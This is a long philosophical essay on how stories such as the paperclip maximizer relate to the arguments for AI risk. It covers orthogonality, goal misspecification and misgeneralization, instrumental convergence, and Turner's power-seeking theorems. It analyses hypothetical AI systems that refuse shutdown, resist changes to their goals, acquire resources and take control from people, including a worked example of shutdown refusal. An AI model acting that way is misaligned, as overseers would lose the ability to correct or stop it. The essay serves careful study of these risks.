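# Stories and Arguments in the Case for AI Risk

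## What is the difference between illustrating an argument and supporting it?

Some researchers and philosophers argue that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, possibly including human extinction. Most people first meet this claim as a story. The best known is the paperclip maximizer, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous. A company builds a very capable AI with one goal, to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI works out that it could make more paperclips with more metal, energy and factories, and that people might switch it off. So it prevents them from doing that, and turns everything it can reach, including people, into paperclips and the means of making them.

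Hardly anyone who tells this story expects it to happen. Defenders of the case for AI risk say that the story makes an argument vivid, and that the argument would be just as good without it. Critics reply that much of the persuasion comes from the story, and that the argument looks much weaker alone.

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means. In the story, paperclips are the final goal and metal is an instrumental one. A utility function U gives every outcome a score, so we can describe an agent as seeking the highest expected score. The expected score of an action a is the sum, over the possible outcomes o, of each outcome's probability times its score: EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o). The paperclip maximizer's U counts only paperclips. Suppose it can run its own factory and make 1,000 for certain, or try to seize a second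 factory, with a 60% chance of ending up with 3,000 and a 40% chance of ending up with none. It tries to seize the factory because the expected score is 0.6 × 3,000 = 1,800, and the calculation doesn't include the effect on the factory's owner.

A scenario is a sequence of future events presented as a forecast, a possibility or an exercise. A structural argument starts from general features of goals, optimization and training, and contains no sequence of events. The structural argument usually given with the paperclip scenario is roughly that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal (the orthogonality thesis) and that most final goals give an agent reason to gain resources and avoid interference (instrumental convergence). A premise or a story is load-bearing if the conclusion loses support without it.

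### Five jobs for a story

People put invented cases to at least five uses, and what would refute a story depends on the use.

The most modest use of a story is illustration. Someone already has an argument for a general claim and tells a story to help others grasp it. If a critic shows that the story is a poor example of the claim, the speaker needs a better story, but the claim is as well supported as before. Anyone who wants to refute the claim has to address the argument.

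A counterexample carries more weight than an illustration. A single exception disproves a universal claim, and if the claim is about what must be true, the exception only has to be possible. For example, philosophers long defined knowledge as justified true belief. Someone who glances at a stopped clock when it happens to be right has a justified true belief about the time, but most philosophers would deny that this person knows the time, so the definition fails. The paperclip story can likewise serve as a counterexample to the claim that any sufficiently intelligent machine must come to care about people. To defend that claim, a critic of the story has to show that such a machine is impossible or isn't a real exception, not just that the story is far-fetched. But a counterexample shows only that a universal claim is false. An argument that catastrophe is likely also needs a bridging premise,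 which connects what is possible to what is probable.

Stories can also prompt an intuition. In *Intuition Pumps*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1996) recalls coining the term "intuition pump" to criticize John Searle's "Chinese room". In Searle's story, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook for shuffling symbols. The reader feels that the man understands nothing, and is supposed to conclude that a computer running a program understands nothing either. Dennett says of intuition pumps in general, "They're not arguments, they're stories", though he thinks they are fine when used carefully and likes to make his own. *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping* quotes advice from Dennett's co-author Douglas Hofstadter, who suggests testing such a story by treating it as a tool with many settings and trying to "turn all the knobs". The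 pump has failed if the intuition comes and goes with details that ought not to matter.

Physicists and economists use imaginary situations as simplified models, leaving out most of the detail to show the effect of one factor clearly. Every such model is unrealistic, and that alone does not refute it. A model fails if something it leaves out would change the result in the real cases people want to learn about. The paperclip maximizer can be read as a model of an agent with a goal, in which case its having only one goal matters if agents with many goals would behave differently.

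Lastly, a story can be a forecast. Events can refute it, and so can earlier evidence that its steps are improbable. Improbability is a serious objection to a forecast but no objection to a counterexample, which is one reason people who argue about the paperclip story so often misunderstand each other.

Illustrating an argument and supporting it are easy to confuse, even for professional philosophers. Searle once demanded in print that Dennett say which of the three premises of the Chinese room argument he rejected. The premises are, roughly, that programs are purely formal, that minds have meanings, and that form alone is not enough for meaning. Dennett quoted the demand in a letter to the *New York Review of Books* and complained that Searle had never answered the published criticisms in detail and had just kept repeating the same thought experiment. Both seem to have had a point. Searle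 did have an argument, and an argument deserves an answer premise by premise. But the main reason offered for the third premise was the story of the man in the room, so the story was supporting a premise, not just illustrating the argument. A defender of AI risk who produces a numbered argument has therefore not yet shown that it doesn't depend on the story.

### The deletion test on Galileo's falling stones

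To test whether an argument depends on a story, a reader can state the conclusion and premises without the characters and props, and check whether each premise still has some support. The reader can then restore the story and change its details one at a time. If the conclusion keeps its support throughout, the story was an illustration. If a detail can't be changed without the conclusion losing support, that detail stands for an unstated premise.

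In *On Thought Experiments* (2004), the philosopher of science John Norton explains why we should expect many details of a thought experiment to have no effect on its conclusion. For example, Newton argued for absolute space from the way water behaves in a spinning bucket, and his argument is the same whether the bucket is wood or leather. On Norton's account, a good thought experiment has a structure that makes it correct, and anyone can change the other details.

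Galileo's falling bodies are a good test case because the story is short and philosophers have discussed it for decades. Aristotle held that a body ten times as heavy as another falls ten times as fast. Fowler's *Galileo on Aristotle and Acceleration* reproduces the dialogue in which Galileo's spokesman, Salviati, supposes that a large stone falls with a speed of eight and a smaller one with a speed of four. If the two are tied together, the slower stone will hold back the faster one, so the pair will fall at a speed of less than eight. But the pair is heavier than the large stone alone, so by Aristotle's rule it should fall at a speed of more than eight.

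Galileo's argument can be stated without the stones. Suppose a body of weight W is joined to a lighter one of weight w. If speed is k times weight, as Aristotle's rule requires, the joined bodies should fall at k(W + w), which is more than kW. But if joining a slower body to a faster one always gives a speed between the two, they should fall at less than kW. The two premises therefore contradict each other. With Galileo's numbers, the first gives a speed of twelve and the second gives a speed between four and eight. *The Function and Limit of Galileo's Falling Bodies Thought Experiment* (El Skaf, 2018) reports a shorter version by the philosopher Tamar Gendler: weight adds up, speed averages out, and a quantity that averages out cannot be directly proportional to one that adds up.

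The contradiction can be derived without mentioning stones, but the premise that joined bodies fall at an intermediate speed still needs a reason. Simplicio, the Aristotelian in Galileo's 1638 dialogue, grants it at once, perhaps because it is so easy to picture. El Skaf finds other grounds in an unpublished manuscript of about 1590, where Galileo appeals to familiar experience: wood falls through air faster than an inflated bladder, and the two together should fall at some speed in between. In the dialogue, Galileo relies instead on the principle that each falling body has a natural speed which only force or resistance can change. In both works, the support for the premise comes from outside the story of the two stones.

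Changing the details of the thought experiment also shows which ones the argument depends on. El Skaf notes that the stones can be yellow or blue, and can weigh 8 and 4 kilograms or 12 and 6, but they must be made of the same material. If speed depended on specific weight (weight per unit volume), joining two bodies would average their specific weights and therefore their speeds, so no contradiction would arise. In 1590, Galileo used this same thought experiment while believing that bodies in a vacuum fall at speeds proportional to their specific weights. He needed further arguments, based on how differences in speed shrink in thinner media and grow over longer falls, to conclude that all bodies fall at the same speed in a vacuum.

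Shape matters too, since gold leaf floats where a nugget drops. In air, the way the stones are joined also matters. El Skaf quotes a calculation by Atkinson and Peijnenburg in which two lead balls side by side on a string reach a final speed between their separate ones. If the same lead is recast as a single ball, it falls faster than either, because it has less surface for the air to drag on. Galileo knew that the larger of two such bodies lands slightly ahead. Salviati admits to a gap of two finger-breadths and asks Simplicio not to hide Aristotle's error of ninety-nine cubits behind it. El Skaf thinks Galileo is entitled to set the gap aside, since he explains it later in the same book.

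The result of the test depends on the conclusion. Without the story, the argument still supports fairly well the claim that weight alone does not set the speed of fall for bodies of the same material and shape. But *Galileo vs. Aristotle on free falling Bodies* (Schrenk, 2004) questions whether Galileo refuted Aristotle at all, and Strohminger's *Two ways of imagining Galileo's experiment* objects that the usual reading attributes to the Aristotelian far too generous an idea of what counts as a body, such as the idea that two stones joined by a string must be one body. Neither the story nor the argument inside it establishes that all bodies fall at the same speed, which is what many people remember Galileo as having proved by thought alone.

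### Can the details always go?

In *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism*, Norton defends what he calls the elimination thesis, which holds that an argument without a good thought experiment's particulars can establish whatever the thought experiment does, though it may be harder to follow. He reasons that pure thought can only transform what people already know, and that the transformations that preserve truth, or its likelihood, are deductive and inductive arguments. He adds that he has yet to find a scientific thought experiment that can't be reconstructed as an argument.

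Norton also points out that vivid stories come in contradictory pairs. In one story, a helicopter rotor pushes down a mass m of air each second at speed v, which gives a lift of mv. If its radius doubles and its rate of turning halves, it sweeps four times the area and moves 2m of air each second at v/2, so the lift is still mv. Repeating this without end gives an infinitely large rotor that stands still and lifts as much as before. The other story starts with a rotor that stands still. It has no lift at any finite size, so doubling it forever should not give it any. Both stories are easy to follow, and at least one is wrong. Readers can't tell which from how vivid the stories are, so Norton advises looking for the bad step in the argument.

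Stuart (2020), in *The Material Theory of Induction and the Epistemology of Thought Experiments*, sees a tension between this and another of Norton's views, that an inductive argument gets its strength from the facts of its subject rather than its form. The objection matters for AI because most of the arguments there are inductive. Rewriting a story as tidy premises does not make it a good argument if the premises about how AI systems behave are wrong.

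Gendler disagrees with Norton more directly. In *Galileo and the indispensability of scientific thought experiment* (1998), she argues that reasoning about particular things in an imaginary scenario can justify conclusions that a straightforward argument from the same information would not. Readers ask themselves what they would expect to see, and answer using knowledge they had never put into words. The story may also show which belief to give up when several conflict. Norton answers with a puzzle from relativity. Someone cuts a rod out of a metal plate and sends it gliding at an angle towards the slot it left. Moving bodies contract, so seen from the plate, the rod is short and passes through, but seen from the rod, the slot is short and the rod cannot pass. The story leads nearly everyone to blame the contraction, when the actual mistake is assuming that the rod and slot are parallel from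 both points of view.

James Robert Brown goes further than Gendler. His *Why Thought Experiments Transcend Empiricism* argues that a few thought experiments let people grasp a law of nature directly, through a kind of perception that does not use the senses. His favourite example is Galileo's. He notes that no new data came in between Aristotle's theory and Galileo's, and that logic alone cannot have settled the matter, since the speed at which bodies fall might have depended on their colour, and tying two red things together does not make them redder. Brown adds that a successful reconstruction would not prove Norton right. Counting molecules could reproduce every judgment of which person is bigger, but people would still be judging by eye. Norton replies that there are signs of when ordinary sight fails, such as dim light or distance, but no such signs for the kind of perception Brown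 describes.

El Skaf objects to both Norton and Brown. Against Norton, he says that some particulars have a crucial function, such as the stones being made of the same material. This seems to be only a partial objection, because one can write "of the same material and shape" into the premises and then leave out the stones. It is still useful as a practical warning that nobody knows which details are unnecessary until they have tried changing them. His objection to Brown is more damaging, because in Brown's favorite example the thought experiment does not establish the law he thinks people perceive.

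Judging stories about AI probably doesn't require settling the whole dispute. Anyone who says that the paperclips merely illustrate an argument has accepted Norton's standard for that story, and must give an argument that works without it. Gendler's view allows a different defence, that imagining the machine draws out something people already know. That is plausible for stones, which everyone has handled, but much less so for a machine far more capable than any person, because readers would mostly be drawing on their experience of ambitious or obsessive people.

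Someone who treats the story as a simplified model still has to work out what it is a model of. In *Models*, the philosopher Nancy Cartwright compares models in physics and economics to fables and parables. A fable generally includes its lesson, such as "slow and steady wins the race" in the tortoise and the hare, while a parable usually needs an interpretation from outside. Writers on AI risk tend to use "parable" more broadly, for any illustrative story. Cartwright thinks models are more like parables, because the right abstract description of what happens in a model is not in the model itself, and she regards where that description should come from as the central problem.

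The paperclip maximizer story is also ambiguous. One reader may take it as advice about how to word instructions to powerful machines, and another as a claim about nearly every goal a capable agent could have. Every event in the story fits both readings, so choosing between them takes a separate argument, or at least some knowledge of what the story was meant to show.

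## What was the paperclip maximizer meant to show?

Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky both wrote about a paperclip-making AI in 2003, and nobody seems to have found an earlier mention. Both used the example to argue against the assumption that a highly intelligent machine would have goals that people could respect. Neither told the version most people now know, in which someone asks a machine for paperclips and it makes far too many.

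Yudkowsky once believed something close to that. In an online discussion with Bostrom, Yudkowsky (1998) argued that if something is objectively the moral thing to do, superintelligent beings will follow the same reasoning and do it. Bostrom was not at all certain that being superintelligent implies being moral, and pointed out that some very intelligent people are very wicked. He added that people would want to make sure that such machines were kind to them, and Yudkowsky answered that making sure of it would be immoral. Yudkowsky (2004) admits in *Re: Conservative Estimation of the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence* that he was mistaken about the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences.

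### The two texts of 2003

On 11 March 2003, Yudkowsky wrote about hostile AIs on the Extropians mailing list, a forum about the future of technology. He wrote that they disturbed him more because he expected them to have none of the qualities under discussion except "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He added that this goal seems stupid to people only because of their own moral make-up. His example in the same thread was AIXI-tl, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical design for an agent that picks whichever actions it calculates will bring the most reward. Yudkowsky thought that such an agent could be superhumanly effective and hostile without being conscious. He used the paperclips to show how empty a powerful mind's goal might be, but did not explain how an AI would come to have that goal.

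Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* uses the example twice. It first appears in a list of ways superintelligence would differ from other technologies, one of which is that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. Bostrom writes that a superintelligence could have the sole goal of serving humanity, with no desire to rebel. It could also have a completely arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and would then resist any attempt to change that goal. Both examples are meant to counter the assumption that any mind must have humanlike motives.

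Later in the paper, Bostrom explains why a machine would resist changing its goal. An agent whose top goal is X judges every option, including changing its goal to Y, by how much X it will bring about. If a machine expects to make a million paperclips with its present goal and a thousand after a change, it will keep the present goal. Bostrom meant this mainly as reassurance, since a machine that starts out friendly would stay friendly for the same reason. He limited the argument to agents with a clearly identified top goal, and thought humans might not have one.

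In the second passage, on the risks of developing superintelligence, Bostrom writes that a well-meaning team of programmers might "make a big mistake in designing its goal system", which could result in a machine that turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. The paperclip goal is the result of their mistake, which could have been either choosing the wrong goal or failing to build a system that had the right one. Readers usually assume the programmers chose the wrong goal, and Bostrom does warn soon afterwards that we should be careful what we wish for, but he doesn't say that the programmers wished for paperclips. He still recommended developing superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, because he thought it could protect humanity from other dangers, such as weapons based on nanotechnology.

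It probably isn't possible to settle who thought of the example first. Yudkowsky's message is the earliest known public mention, by more than four months. Bostrom presented his paper at a conference in Baden-Baden that began on 28 July 2003, and it was on his website by 5 August, but he must have written it some time before the conference. The paper cites Yudkowsky on other matters and credits nobody for the paperclips. In the podcast interview *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018), Yudkowsky said that as far as he knew the idea was his, though "It could still be Bostrom." In 2023 he offered $200 for an earlier and fuller message that he remembered sending, but there is no public sign that anyone has found it.

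### Three claims that share one story

People now use the paperclip maximizer to illustrate at least three different claims.

One idea it was meant to show is the orthogonality thesis, that intelligence does not guarantee sensible goals. In his conversation with Harris, Yudkowsky defends the thesis by imagining a visitor from another dimension who offers humanity a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip. People would work out how to make enormous numbers of paperclips, and they would still grow food and do research. A machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake could use all the same plans. It would only have to keep working out which course of action leads to the most paperclips, which is a question of fact, and then take that course. Yudkowsky grants that some agents, including humans, change their goals as they become smarter. He claims only that a mind can be highly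 intelligent and want nothing but paperclips, with no defect in its reasoning.

Most people associate the story with goal misspecification, in which someone gives a powerful AI a badly worded or badly chosen objective and the AI carries it out literally. In *Let's make paperclips!*, Arun calls the maximizer a thought experiment about "poorly specified artificial intelligence".

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* explains why a more modest instruction might also fail. Suppose the AI's goal is to make exactly one million paperclips, and its utility function gives 1 for success and 0 for anything else. It makes them and is 99.9999% sure that it has counted correctly, so its expected score is 0.999999. If counting again and correcting any error would raise that to 0.9999999, the AI counts again, because nothing in its goal penalizes using metal or energy. It may go on to build better counting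 equipment. The designers could add a penalty for using resources, but they would have to get that right too. In 2003, Bostrom had suggested another remedy, which was to ask the superintelligence to work out what people meant. That would help with clumsy wording, but only if the machine already had the goal of doing what people meant.

The third claim is about goal misgeneralization, in which the designers reward a useful goal and training produces a different one. Suppose a company trains an AI to keep offices well supplied, and in every training run the best-supplied offices are also the ones with the most paperclips. An AI whose goal is well-supplied offices and an AI whose goal is paperclips would behave identically in training and earn the same reward, so training would not favor either one. The company may find out which AI it has only when the AI can get more paperclips in a way that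 doesn't help any office. The company never asked for paperclips, and wording its request more carefully would not have prevented the problem.

| Claim | Premises it needs | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence does not guarantee sensible goals | A mind can be very good at finding means to an end while its end is worthless, and becoming smarter need not change the end | A proof that such a mind is impossible, or that any sufficiently intelligent mind must adopt moral goals |
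| A powerful AI carries out a bad instruction literally (misspecification) | The stated objective leaves out something people care about; the AI pursues the objective as stated; nobody corrects it in time | Good evidence that powerful AIs act on what people mean, or that people can reliably correct them |
| Training for a useful goal yields a different one (misgeneralization) | Several goals fit the behavior that training rewards; the AI ends up with an unintended one; the difference does serious harm in new situations | Good evidence that training reliably produces the intended goal, or that tests catch the harmful differences first |

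### From paperclips to squiggles

Yudkowsky says the last of these was his point all along, or something close to it. He told Harris that his original worry was a "randomly rolled utility function" whose maximum happens to be a tiny molecular shape that looks like a paperclip. As people retold the story, it became one about an AI that runs a paperclip factory. Yudkowsky thinks this version is wrong on two counts. He expects the first AI with general intelligence to come from a laboratory that is trying to build one, and he says the people there are "not dumb enough" to tell it to make paperclips. He worries instead that it's technically hard to get an AI to have a particular goal, keep it and act on it.

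The molecular shape is part of a further idea, which depends on a utility function that counts anything shaped like a paperclip, whatever its size. A tonne of metal makes a million one-gram paperclips, but if a molecule-sized version weighs 10⁻¹⁸ grams, the same tonne makes 10²⁴ of them. A maximizer with that utility function would therefore make the tiny ones.

On 27 October 2022, Yudkowsky complained on Twitter about the popular reading and called its lesson "false and not valuable". By April 2023, the wiki shared by the forum LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety researchers, had renamed the idea "squiggle maximizer". The edit history of the Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* shows that the editors first credited the idea to Bostrom, then to conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and finally to Yudkowsky's message to the Extropians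 list. They also wrote that "the originally intended lesson" was about inner alignment, meaning whether training gives an AI the goal its designers intended, but later weakened this to a report of what Yudkowsky "has since stated".

Several readers objected to the complaint. One, who came across it in January 2023, could not see what was wrong with an example used almost everywhere, including in Bostrom's book and popular introductions to AI risk. Another asked why Yudkowsky, who had a widely read blog, had waited so long to correct a misunderstanding about something he considered so important.

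Other readers objected to the new name because the paperclip maximizer and the squiggle maximizer are different ideas with different lessons. They argued that a story's origin does not decide what it means now, and that the paperclip version is still a good one for newcomers. One also asked for an argument that molecular squiggles are a more likely outcome than paperclips or anything else, which the entry does not seem to contain. The renaming was also incomplete. LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)* still describes an AI that maximizes "the number of paperclips", and concludes that a safe AI would need human values programmed into it or the ability to infer them. That advice does little to address the worry that an AI may not end up with the goal its designers chose.

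The readers seem to be right that the two ideas are distinct. Yudkowsky's verdict on the popular lesson also looks too harsh, because designers can state an objective badly without being stupid enough to ask for endless paperclips. His complaint is stronger against the popular story's assumption that developers already know how to give an AI whatever goal they choose and need only choose carefully. The story also leads some people to decide that AI risk is not serious, because they correctly notice that no one would build the machine it describes. One commenter blamed the habit of always using the same example, since people who hear several can work out what they have in common.

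### Does the later account match the 2003 wording?

Yudkowsky's later account only partly matches the message of March 2003. He told Harris that he had been answering someone who thought that whatever smarter beings create will be worthwhile, and that paperclips stood for something worthless even on a very broad-minded view. That fits the message well. But the message contains nothing about designers who aim for one goal and get another, or about random utility functions or molecules.

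Yudkowsky's message from the following year, *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics* (2004), gives his later account little support. It uses paperclips as an example of a goal that stays constant while the AI learns. His correspondent Keith Henson had suggested that an AI might consider what paperclips are for and move on to report covers or magnetic media. Yudkowsky asked why that would matter to a mind that only wants paperclips. He added that people who want something else "should not build a paperclip optimization process", which suggests that the builders choose the goal. This was a passing remark, but it is closer to the version he later rejected than to the one he says he meant.

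His memory may still be right. The March 2003 message refers back to AIs he had already been discussing, so the fuller message he remembers may exist. For now, the surviving texts support the orthogonality reading, and the evidence that he originally meant misgeneralization is his recollection from 2018 and later. Bostrom's first passage is also about orthogonality, and his second fits both misspecification and misgeneralization.

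The history helps explain why arguments about the story so often go wrong, though it can't show which of the three claims is true. A critic who says that no company would ask for unlimited paperclips has a good objection to the factory version, but that objection doesn't apply to the claim about training. Evidence that an AI understands instructions well would make one kind of misreading less likely, but the AI could understand what people want and still pursue something else. The claims are not completely independent, because if high intelligence guaranteed good goals, a superintelligent AI would not keep pursuing a bad one, whether it came from a careless instruction or from training.

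Accepting one of the claims does not establish the others either. Yudkowsky listed orthogonality and instrumental convergence as separate items when he asked the economist Bryan Caplan which steps of the case for AI risk he denied. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" and was still not alarmed. His position is consistent, because a possible mind may still be very unlikely. Changing his mind would take evidence about the goals that real methods of building AI tend to produce, and the paperclip story doesn't contain any.

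## What argument remains when the story is removed?

Without its characters and props, the case for AI risk is an argument with five premises:

1. People will build highly capable AI systems that pursue goals. (Forecast)
2. Almost any level of capability can go with almost any final goal. (Conceptual)
3. Training does not reliably give a system the final goal that its developers intended. (Empirical)
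4. Most final goals give a capable system reason to gain resources and avoid interference. (Conceptual in its informal version, mathematical in its formal one)
5. A system that acted on those reasons could succeed, even against human resistance. (Forecast)

If all five premises hold, an AI system could permanently take control of the future away from people. A critic has to show different things depending on whether a premise is conceptual, mathematical, empirical or a forecast. Someone can refute a conceptual premise by finding a contradiction in it. A valid proof settles a mathematical premise, but only for things that satisfy the proof's assumptions. Empirical premises need evidence from real systems. A forecast can turn out false because people heard it and acted on it.

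Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued for premises 2 and 4, the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence, with hardly any story. Paperclips appear there only as one possible goal, along with counting the grains of sand on Boracay and calculating digits of pi. Four years earlier, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had argued that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives", which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted" (quoted in Bostrom 2012). Bostrom prefers not to call them drives, noting that nobody would say people have a drive to file their tax returns, even though most have good reason to.

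The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a leading version of the whole argument in a 2021 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Thorstad (2026) sets out its six steps in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*: (1) by 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents; (2) people will have strong incentives to do so; (3) it will be much harder to build aligned agents, whose goals are the ones people want them to have, than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy; (4) some of the misaligned ones will seek power over people; (5) this will grow into the disempowerment of all humanity; and (6) that will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith makes each step conditional on the ones before it, so the probability of the conclusion is the product of the six steps' probabilities. Someone who assigns 80% to every step should assign about 26% to the conclusion,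 and someone who assigns 95% should assign about 74%.

### Possible, tractable or likely

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is a claim about possible agents. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which leaves out wisdom and moral insight. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will come on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on any other day. Parfit thinks this is irrational. Bostrom takes no position, because the man could be a superb planner either way. He reasons the same way about morality. Even if there are moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, a machine might plan brilliantly without being able to understand them fully.

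This makes the thesis easy to defend but opens it to an objection. A critic who thinks that moral insight comes with general intelligence can reply that Bostrom has separated the two by definition, though they may always occur together in minds anyone could build. The objection leaves open the possibility of intelligence without moral insight, but it bears on two stronger claims also called orthogonality.

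One remaining argument is about whether some goals make an agent harder to build. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky distinguishes two forms of the thesis. The weak form is that for any given goal, an agent with that goal is possible. The strong form is that such an agent need be no more complicated or defective than the goal itself requires. No agent could be good at an impossible goal, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. But paperclips are easy to make, so if the strong form is true, a mind that wants only paperclips could be as good at science as any other. The strong form would be false if a machine had to overlook how pointless paperclips are to keep wanting them, and if that blind spot also made it a worse engineer. The strong form doesn't require every design to suit every goal. AIXI-tl, for example, can care only about its own inputs, such as a reward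 signal.

The other claim is that the AI systems people actually build will probably have bad goals, or at least that their goals can't be predicted from their intelligence. Neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky gives the thesis this meaning. Bostrom explains in a note that it concerns logical possibility and doesn't imply that giving a machine a particular goal would be easy in practice. Yudkowsky writes that it doesn't address whether researchers would want to build a paperclip maximizer or a nice AI. Bostrom also claims that an AI with a goal like counting sand would be easier to create than one with humanlike values. That is closer to a claim about likelihood, but he hardly argues for it there, and people don't always build what is easiest to build.

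The paperclip story is a counterexample, so it supports only the claim that a machine like the one it describes is possible. It can't show that such a machine would be no harder to build than any other, because the storyteller assumes that the machine works.

Critics often charge that writers on AI risk slide between these versions, defending the possibility when challenged and then talking as if they had shown that a friendly AI is improbable. The name probably encourages this, since many people use "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". Even a careful skeptic can make the same move. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow first describes orthogonality as the claim that intelligence doesn't rule out any goal. He later writes that we can therefore infer nothing about an AI's desires from its intelligence, and should treat the desires of an AI that nobody designed carefully as a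 random draw from all possible desires. That doesn't follow, because a process that can produce anything may still produce some things far more often than others. A printing press can print any sequence of letters, and nearly all sequences are gibberish, but nearly all books make sense. Gallow does say that he is granting the random draw for the sake of argument, and that training an AI for a task might well make it want to do that task.

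Defenders have a good reply, which is that orthogonality only has to remove the reassurance that any AI clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough to be good. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses orthogonality in roughly this way. He combines it with the separate premise that alignment is hard, and concludes only that developers shouldn't be extremely confident about an agent's goals before they deploy it.

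The weaker reply is that very few possible goals are good for people, so we should expect to miss them unless we have a special reason to think otherwise. Yudkowsky appeals to the size of the space of possible minds. If it takes a million bits to describe a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, and a claim that none of them has some property has that many chances to be false. This is a reasonable argument that strange minds are possible, but it is a poor guide to which minds people will build, because developers aim at particular goals and how often they miss is an empirical question.

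### How the power-seeking theorems work

Bostrom's case for instrumental convergence is informal. An agent can do more for its goal if it survives, so it has a reason to do so even if it places no value on its own life. Matter and energy are useful for almost any project. Most goals also give an agent reason to keep the same final goal, to become more intelligent and to develop better technology. Bostrom allows for exceptions, such as an agent with equally powerful rivals, or one that would lose more by acquiring extra resources than it would gain from them.

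In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) looked for a version of the argument that they could prove. They used Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves among a finite number of states by choosing actions. A reward function gives each state a number. A policy specifies what the agent does in every state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible over time. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

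Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. For a state s, they average over possible reward functions R to find how well an agent could do from there:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it starts, and the fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck forever in one state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

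Their theorems are about what is optimal for "most" reward functions, where "most" is defined by taking a reward function and counting all the ways to shuffle its numbers among the states. Suppose an agent can go left to a few options, or right to a larger set that contains a copy of those on the left. Whenever a shuffle makes left better, swapping the rewards of the matching states gives a shuffle that makes right better, and no two shuffles that favor left give the same one. So at least as many shuffles favor right as favor left. The theorem compares the number of shuffles on each side, not how often anyone would train an agent with them.

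In the model, shutdown is a state that the agent can never leave. An agent that maximizes its average reward over the long run will avoid that state under most shuffles of its rewards, because another outcome usually yields more. In Pac-Man, for example, running into a ghost ends the game, while staying alive keeps thousands of other outcomes possible. So the best policy for most reward functions is to stay alive, even though most of those functions are unrelated to the game's usual score.

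Turner and colleagues prove less than people sometimes say they do. They conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal agents which care enough about the future would also accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also write that nobody yet formally understands when seeking POWER leads an agent to disempower others.

### Four outcomes and a request to shut down

A much smaller example has the same structure. Suppose the operators ask a system to shut down. If it complies, the result is outcome S. If it refuses, it can bring about whichever it likes best of A, B and C. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to rank the four outcomes. S comes first in 6 of them, and A, B or C comes first in the other 18. So if all the rankings are equally likely, the system has a 75% chance of preferring to refuse. It doesn't have to fear shutdown or value its own existence for this to be true, because refusing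 lets it choose among three of the four outcomes.

Now suppose the developers train the system to shut down on request, and S becomes its top preference in 90% of cases. The chance of refusal falls to 10%. (If training leaves the ranking random in the other 10% of cases, the chance is 7.5%, because S still comes top in a quarter of them.) The system would still refuse under 18 of the 24 rankings, but those 18 now have a combined probability of 10%, or about 0.6% each. The 6 rankings under which it would comply have a combined probability of 90%, or 15% each.

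Adding more outcomes widens the gap. With 99 alternatives to shutdown, 99% of rankings favor refusing, but the chance of refusal is still 10% if training works as often as before. Counting rankings is a reasonable way to form an expectation when we know nothing about where a system's goals came from, but we nearly always know something. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

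A 10% chance of refusal would still be alarming in a system powerful enough to get its way. But the 10% came from an assumption about how well training works, and the theorem can't show whether that assumption is right.

### Does the result apply to trained systems?

Turner now warns readers against applying the original result to AI systems. In May 2023 Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a forum post about the theorem, calling the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". Turner objects that the post gives a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do. During training, reward makes a system more likely to repeat whatever earned the reward, and the finished system may not be aiming at reward at all. A dog that gets biscuits for sitting may acquire a habit of sitting without planning to maximize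 biscuits. If trained systems are like that, a theorem about how to maximize reward need not describe them.

The objection is less damaging to later versions of the theorem. Turner and Tadepalli showed in 2022 that a similar result holds even for agents that aren't close to optimal. An agent's decision procedure only has to be "retargetable", which roughly means that changing some setting can redirect it from one outcome to another. If a procedure is as easy to point at A, B or C as at S, most settings will point it somewhere other than S. In the 2023 note, Turner describes this follow-up as more realistic about reward. The result is still a count of settings, though, and developers don't choose settings blindly.

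In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar made an argument that applies more closely to trained systems. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI systems, they considered only goals compatible with what happened in training, and argued that an agent with such a goal is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. The four outcomes show how this could happen. Suppose training teaches the system to prefer A to B and B to C, but nobody ever asks it to shut down. Shutdown (S) could then come first, second, third or last in the system's ranking, and only one of these four rankings puts it first. If they are equally likely, the chance of refusal is again 75%, even though the training succeeded in everything it covered.

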